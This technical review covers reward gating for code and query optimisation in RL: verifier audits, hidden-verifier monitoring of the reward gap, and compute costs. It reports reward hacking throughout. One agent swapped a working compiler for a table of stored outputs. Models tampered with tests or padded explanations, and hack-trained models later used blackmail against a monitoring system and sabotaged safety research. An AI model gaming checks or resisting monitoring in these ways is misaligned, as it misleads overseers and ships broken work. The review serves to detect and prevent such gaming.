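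The stronger tests also need an audit. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed them and found that only 47.6 per cent were wrong. The others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. Resampling whole problems gives an interval of 36.4 to 60.5 per cent for the share of programs that were wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give about 45.7 to 49.4 per cent, which is far too narrow.

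An audit of policy outputs can report the share of accepted outputs that are wrong or the share of wrong outputs that are accepted. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports the first, a false-accept rate of 2.0 per cent, based on 99 valid outputs among 101 accepted. A mutant test measures the second. The two rates differ greatly when the policy is weak. If 95 of 100 rollouts are wrong and the gate accepts 5 per cent of those, about five wrong programs pass along with the five correct ones, so about half the accepted programs are wrong.

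### Watching the gap during training

The policy changes as it learns, so an audit from before training goes out of date. The remedy is to score a sample of rollouts with a stronger verifier whose verdict never enters the reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the gap as

g = Ĵ − J

where Ĵ is the average score under the training reward and J is the average under the independent measure, on the same scale. The paper advises reporting both scores and the change in the gap since the start. A gap that was there from the beginning means that the gate is too lenient. If the gap widens, the policy is learning to use that leniency.

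For speed training, the hidden verifier could use new input sizes, a separate clock, and proofs or whole-system tests that are too slow to run on every rollout. If 1 per cent of rollouts are hacks, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, by the 3/p rule. The highest-scoring rollouts are also worth checking, since the update reinforces those most.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, show that the reward alone can be misleading. They trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Software can calculate exactly which reasons were relevant in this task. One training verifier failed to penalise irrelevant reasons, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. The reward reached 0.940 while the exact score, which training never used, fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

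Before training, the researchers had measured each verifier's *selection error*, which is how often it scores the worse of two outputs higher, with a tie counted as half an error. It was 0.208 for the verifier that missed padding. This measure suits group-relative training. In a speed task, the builder could calculate it from the full reward, so that ranking a fast wrong program above a slow correct one counts as an error.

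A hidden verifier should check the supervised examples too. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the puzzle and its test. The reward came from the test, while a hidden calculation recorded whether the solution was right. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All had passed the visible test, but about 1.2 per cent were hacks. After further reinforcement learning, one of these models cheated on over 96 per cent of problems. Filtering the examples with the hidden calculation would have removed the hacks.

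When the gap widens, the builder should pause the run, inspect the rollouts on which the verifiers disagree, and repair the gate. Using the strong verifier as the reward only occasionally may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which preventing collapse required a correct verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. If the builder adds the hidden verifier to the reward, they also need a new hidden verifier for monitoring.

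### Visible and held-out scores in self-improving agents

Hidden tests that resemble the visible ones may reveal little. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents, found that held-out tests did little to help detect hacks, while a language-model judge did well on clear cases. A 2026 workshop paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, used hidden evaluations that differed more from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, includes the full workshop paper in an appendix.

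The study tested agents running Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5, and did not train any models. The agents edited code for 100 steps, received a visible score after each edit and built on the versions that scored well. On 43 kernel tasks, the visible score was the speedup of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of a complete model using the kernel. On ten algorithm-design tasks, the visible score used a few test cases and the hidden score used the full set.

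The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. By that definition, 73.8 per cent of the kernel results and 46.8 per cent of the algorithm results were hacks. The gap between the share of kernel tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

These rates are not rates of cheating, because a genuinely faster kernel may barely change the whole system's running time, and timing noise can then make it count as a hack. The growing gap still means that most of the later gains did not carry over to real use, whatever the reason.

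Zhao and colleagues also had the agents review their own work for signs of hacking, but the results were too inconsistent for self-review to replace a stronger check. On the kernel tasks, a review after a random 15 per cent of steps cut the hacking rate from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent, but reviews after 10 or 20 per cent of steps did not lower it. A review after every improvement cut the rate to 59.1 per cent on the kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on the algorithm tasks.

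*SpecBench* reports a clearer case of cheating. An agent asked to build a C compiler first wrote a genuine one, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search later replaced it with a table of stored outputs that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Adding more demanding visible tests cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 points for a database task, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

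*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) applied the same kernel design to agents that repeatedly rewrote their own software and found that later versions hacked less.

### When rewarded hacks affect other behaviour

Rewarding hacks may affect a model's wider behaviour as well as its code. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that had learned to hack coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the general effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and included hints about the available exploits in the prompt.

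By the end of training, models that learned to hack did so almost every time. They also became more likely to misbehave in unrelated scenarios, such as one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Models trained on a version without the exploits did not show this increase.

*Inoculation prompting* also prevented it. This technique tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting, so that it does not learn to associate the hacks with misbehaviour in general. However, Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in another replication.

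A third method failed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed that view when asked, but after learning to hack it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without seeing the documents.

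For speed training, closing the gap in the gate is better than inoculation, because an inoculated model still hacks and writes incorrect code. It is less clear whether rewarding honest mistakes also leads to wider misbehaviour. The models in this experiment had been told about the exploits, but the bugs that passed the weak tests in Zhang's study looked like sincere attempts, and that study did not test for it.

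## What gating adds to the cost of training

A gated speed reward raises the cost of training because the checks take machine time, timing needs hardware that is running nothing else, some rollouts provide no training signal, and engineers have to build and maintain the evaluator.

In the clearest measurement, training took about 25 per cent longer when Chambon and colleagues replaced the original tests with their larger, improved set. Adding a speed reward as well changed the training time by less than 5 per cent, because the software was already running every program on those tests and ranking the times takes little computation.

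Two effects account for about 20 of the 25 per cent, if rollout generation is what limits training speed. The extra test runs lengthened rollout generation by about 15 per cent. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the stricter tests also raised the share of batches with no learning signal from 25 to 28 per cent, so the model had to generate about 4 per cent more rollouts for the same number of updates.

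The tests run on CPUs, but any delay holds up the GPUs. A 7-billion-parameter run used eight nodes of eight H100 GPUs for about a day, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. A 32-billion-parameter run used 32 nodes for a day and a half, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. A quarter more training time would add about 375 GPU-hours for the small model and 2,300 for the large one. Extra CPUs for testing are therefore a good investment whenever GPUs would otherwise wait.

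The researchers also checked whether ordinary training would have been a better use of the time. They compared two versions of the smaller model, one after 7,000 steps with a speed reward and the other after 10,000 steps of correctness training on the original tests. Correctness was about the same, but the speed-trained version scored 17.6 per cent at p30, compared with 7.7 per cent for the other.

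### Separate figures and totals

Only some papers report the cost of checking separately from the rest of training.

| Work | Hardware | Reported time | Separate figure for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chambon and colleagues, 7B | 64 H100 GPUs | About 1 day | About 25% for improved tests, under 5% for the speed reward |
| Chambon and colleagues, 32B | 256 H100 GPUs | About 1.5 days | As above |
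| Rai and colleagues | One L4 GPU | About 7 hours for two runs | About 1 ms of CPU time per rollout for hidden databases |
| Tehrani and colleagues | H100 GPUs | Three weeks of evaluations | 227.6 hours saved by caching |
| Huang and Miao, 8B | Hosted training, one database machine | 20.4 hours | None |
| Huang and Miao, 32B | Hosted training, one database machine | 25.0 hours | None |
| Li and colleagues | 8 A800 GPUs | 34.9 hours, after 6.3 days of data construction | None |

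Rai and colleagues report that the hidden copies take about a millisecond of processor time per rollout, which is so little because their databases are tiny. Each run had 1,440 rollouts, so the copies took about a second and a half in roughly three and a half hours of training. Two full-sized copies of a 10-gigabyte database would roughly triple the time needed to compare results, so hidden copies of a large database should be much smaller than the original.

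In Huang and Miao's first reinforcement learning stage, the larger model's token bill was four times the smaller one's ($21.34 against $5.38), but the stage took only 27 per cent longer (11.93 hours against 9.43). Database work such as checking, which does not depend on the size of the model, may therefore have taken much of the time, though the hosted service may also have given the larger model more hardware. The full token bills, $12.95 for the smaller model and $52.08 for the larger, do not include the database machine.

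### A budget for query rewriting

Huang and Miao trained SPA on 1,600 queries in that first stage, with 16 rewrites of each, so one pass requires 25,600 checks. If the rewrites ran one after another and each reached the 120-second timeout, the pass would take about 853 hours, or five weeks.

Real queries are usually much faster. The original TPC-DS queries in SPA's evaluation took a median of 3.26 seconds and a mean of 30.92 seconds. 25,600 runs would take 23 hours at the median time or 220 hours at the mean. A minority of very slow queries raises the mean, so the time limit affects the total running time more than the speed of a typical query does.

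A limit tied to each original query would save much of the time spent running slow rewrites. If the original takes 5 seconds, a bad rewrite can occupy a worker for 24 times as long under a 120-second limit. A limit of three times the original's runtime, like the one Ramasubramanian and colleagues use for C++ programs, would stop it after 15 seconds. Slow and extremely slow rewrites would then get the same reward, which is a small loss.

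Running each original query once before training, the earlier remedy for slow queries, would take at most 53 hours if they ran one at a time, with a 120-second limit on each. It would avoid generating 16 rewrites of a query that is too slow to check.

Proofs take less machine time than the worst-case runs. Microsoft's QO-Verify took a median of 1.2 seconds per check, and at that rate 25,600 attempts would take about 8.5 hours. The actual total would be higher because the slowest tenth of checks took at least 17.5 seconds each and would need over 12 hours on their own. Proofs cannot replace the runs, because QO-Verify confirmed only about a quarter of the rewrites in its evaluation and even a proved rewrite has to be timed.

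### Parallel workers and idle hardware

Sixteen workers that did not interfere with one another would cut the 853 hours to 53. Running queries while the model generates its next rollouts, as Li and colleagues do, saves more time, because a step then takes about as long as the slower task instead of both combined.

Workers on one machine, however, interfere with each other because they share its processors, memory and disk. If running 16 queries together doubles the time each one takes, the machine still finishes eight times as many queries per hour as it would running them one at a time. But a rewrite that is 1.5 times as fast as the original will appear to run at 0.75 times the original's speed if the original was timed alone and the rewrite alongside 15 other queries.

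A sensible compromise is to check equivalence in parallel, then time the rewrites that pass one at a time. A busy machine may cause a timeout, but it does not normally change the rows a query returns. Chambon and colleagues similarly accept correctness results from busy training machines if the time limits are generous, but keep those machines' timings out of the reward.

Evaluations of GPU kernels can't share hardware as easily. Liu and colleagues allow one task per GPU and start a fresh process for every evaluation, because a faulty kernel can leave the GPU software in a broken state. Their training had 300 steps, 16 rollouts per prompt and up to three turns per rollout. With 16 prompts per step, that comes to as many as 230,400 evaluations. Assuming ten seconds each, these would take 640 GPU-hours. At the 30 minutes per candidate that CUDA-L1 uses, they would take 115,200 GPU-hours.

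The choice of tasks also affects how much time gating adds to training. Tehrani and colleagues train only on problems whose PyTorch version takes between 1 millisecond and 1 second. Timing noise would dominate on shorter tasks, and longer ones would slow down training. They time the kernel, the PyTorch version and the compiled version, each with 3 warm-up runs and 100 timed runs. If all three run at about the same speed, this takes about 0.3 seconds for a 1-millisecond task and about five minutes for a 1-second task.

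### Cheap checks first

An evaluator saves time by running its quickest checks first, so that candidates that fail them skip the slower ones. For a database query, a good order is to parse the text, have the database compile it into an execution plan, compare that plan with the original query's, run the query on small test databases, run it on a large one, and finally time it. The first three steps do not execute the query. The next table applies this order to SPA's 25,600 rewrites, with all times and rejections assumed for illustration.

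| Step | Assumed time per rewrite | Rewrites reaching it | Assumed rejections | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | 0.01 s | 25,600 | 600 | 4 minutes |
| Compile | 0.1 s | 25,000 | 5,000 | 42 minutes |
| Compare plans | 0.01 s | 20,000 | 5,000 | 3 minutes |
| Small databases | 1 s | 15,000 | 5,000 | 4.2 hours |
| Large database | 20 s | 10,000 | 2,000 | 55.6 hours |
| Three timed runs | 60 s | 8,000 | none | 133.3 hours |

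The total is 194 hours of machine time. An evaluator that sent all 20,000 compiled rewrites straight to the large database, then timed every one with matching results, would need about 329 hours. This estimate assumes that the rewrites with unchanged plans are correct and that the large database exposes the same errors as the small ones. Of the 135 hours saved, plan comparison accounts for 111 and the small databases for 24.

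The reward rule limits how early the evaluator can stop. A collapsed reward gives every failure the same score, so the evaluator can reject a rewrite with an unchanged plan without running it. SPA gives some reward for equivalence even when the plan is unchanged, so it compares results before plans and can skip only the timed runs. Graded penalties also limit early stopping, because the evaluator has to find out how a rewrite failed.

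Even when the quickest checks run first, timing takes more than two-thirds of the total. The run on the large database already gives a rough time, so the evaluator could repeat the measurement only for rewrites that might beat the original. If half of the 8,000 were clearly slower, this would save another 67 hours. The cut-off would have to be generous, because a rough time from a shared machine can be far off.

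### Reusing earlier results

A policy often writes the same program more than once. Tehrani and colleagues store the result of every evaluation and check each new kernel against the earlier ones before running it, ignoring differences in comments and formatting. Over three weeks, about 16 per cent of kernels matched an earlier one, which avoided 227.6 hours of evaluation. If those kernels would have taken as long to evaluate as the rest, the remaining evaluations took about 1,200 hours.

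If a cache stores a speed measurement that happened to be too fast, every later copy of that kernel receives the same inflated reward. Stored times also become outdated as the speed of the test machines drifts. But a cache gives identical programs in a group identical scores, so training does not rank them by timing noise. A builder could store failures permanently and let stored times expire after a few hours. Even a stored failure may be wrong, because a timeout can result from a busy machine rather than a slow program.

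To evaluate finished models, Chambon and colleagues sample 20 solutions to each test problem, run them all once, and save the verdict and time for every test. They can then apply different speed criteria to the saved results without running the model or the programs again.

### Screening rewards before training

A full training run with an unsuitable reward can waste more compute than any single check uses. Chambon and colleagues avoided many such runs by screening speed thresholds in a simulator. It scores human solutions whose test results and running times are already recorded, so it needs no GPU and doesn't have to run any programs.

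The saving is large because each added setting multiplies the number of possible designs. The simulator's settings for test filters, time limits, tolerances and ranking thresholds give nearly 1,600 combinations. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on all of them would take about 2.4 million GPU-hours. The researchers trained it on about twenty, which took an estimated 30,000 GPU-hours.

The simulator cannot replace direct measurement of timing noise. Its estimate of noise in the pass-rate curve was uncorrelated with the trained model's p30 score (rank correlation −0.002). Human solutions also differ from the output of an untrained model, which may fail every test. The researchers did not train the designs they had screened out, so their results do not show how many good ones the simulator rejected.

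### Data, engineering and repeated runs

Preparing the training data can take longer than the training. Li and colleagues spent 6.3 days turning 3,000 starting queries into 11,675 slow ones, over four times the 34.9 hours that training took. Their software had to run each variant to confirm that it was slower and still returned the right rows. The data is reusable, so a builder can prepare it once and train several models on it.

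The engineering work is harder to quantify. Liu and colleagues needed a server that assigns tasks to GPUs, restarts failed workers and resubmits unfinished jobs. Chambon and colleagues trained 16 models to test how often they had to update their correction for drift in the test service. They measured the share of solutions that were both correct and in the fastest tenth. Changing the correction used during training usually shifted this share by only one to three percentage points, but changing the one used for scoring moved one model's share from 41.1 to 5.8 per cent. A training run of a day or two can therefore keep one correction, but each new evaluation needs a fresh one.

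Ordinary software bugs can also look like a failed reward. Rai and colleagues fixed three before their reported runs. One made the evaluation draw identical samples for each prompt. Another rounded away part of what the model had learned, leaving 38 to 61 per cent of its weights unchanged.

Finding out whether the gate helped also requires repeated runs. Rai and colleagues compared three pairs of runs, which took about 21 hours and cost around $15, and the pairs gave conflicting results on whether the hidden copies helped. Three pairs of runs on the 7-billion-parameter model of Chambon and colleagues would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, far more than the 300 or so that the improved tests add to one run.
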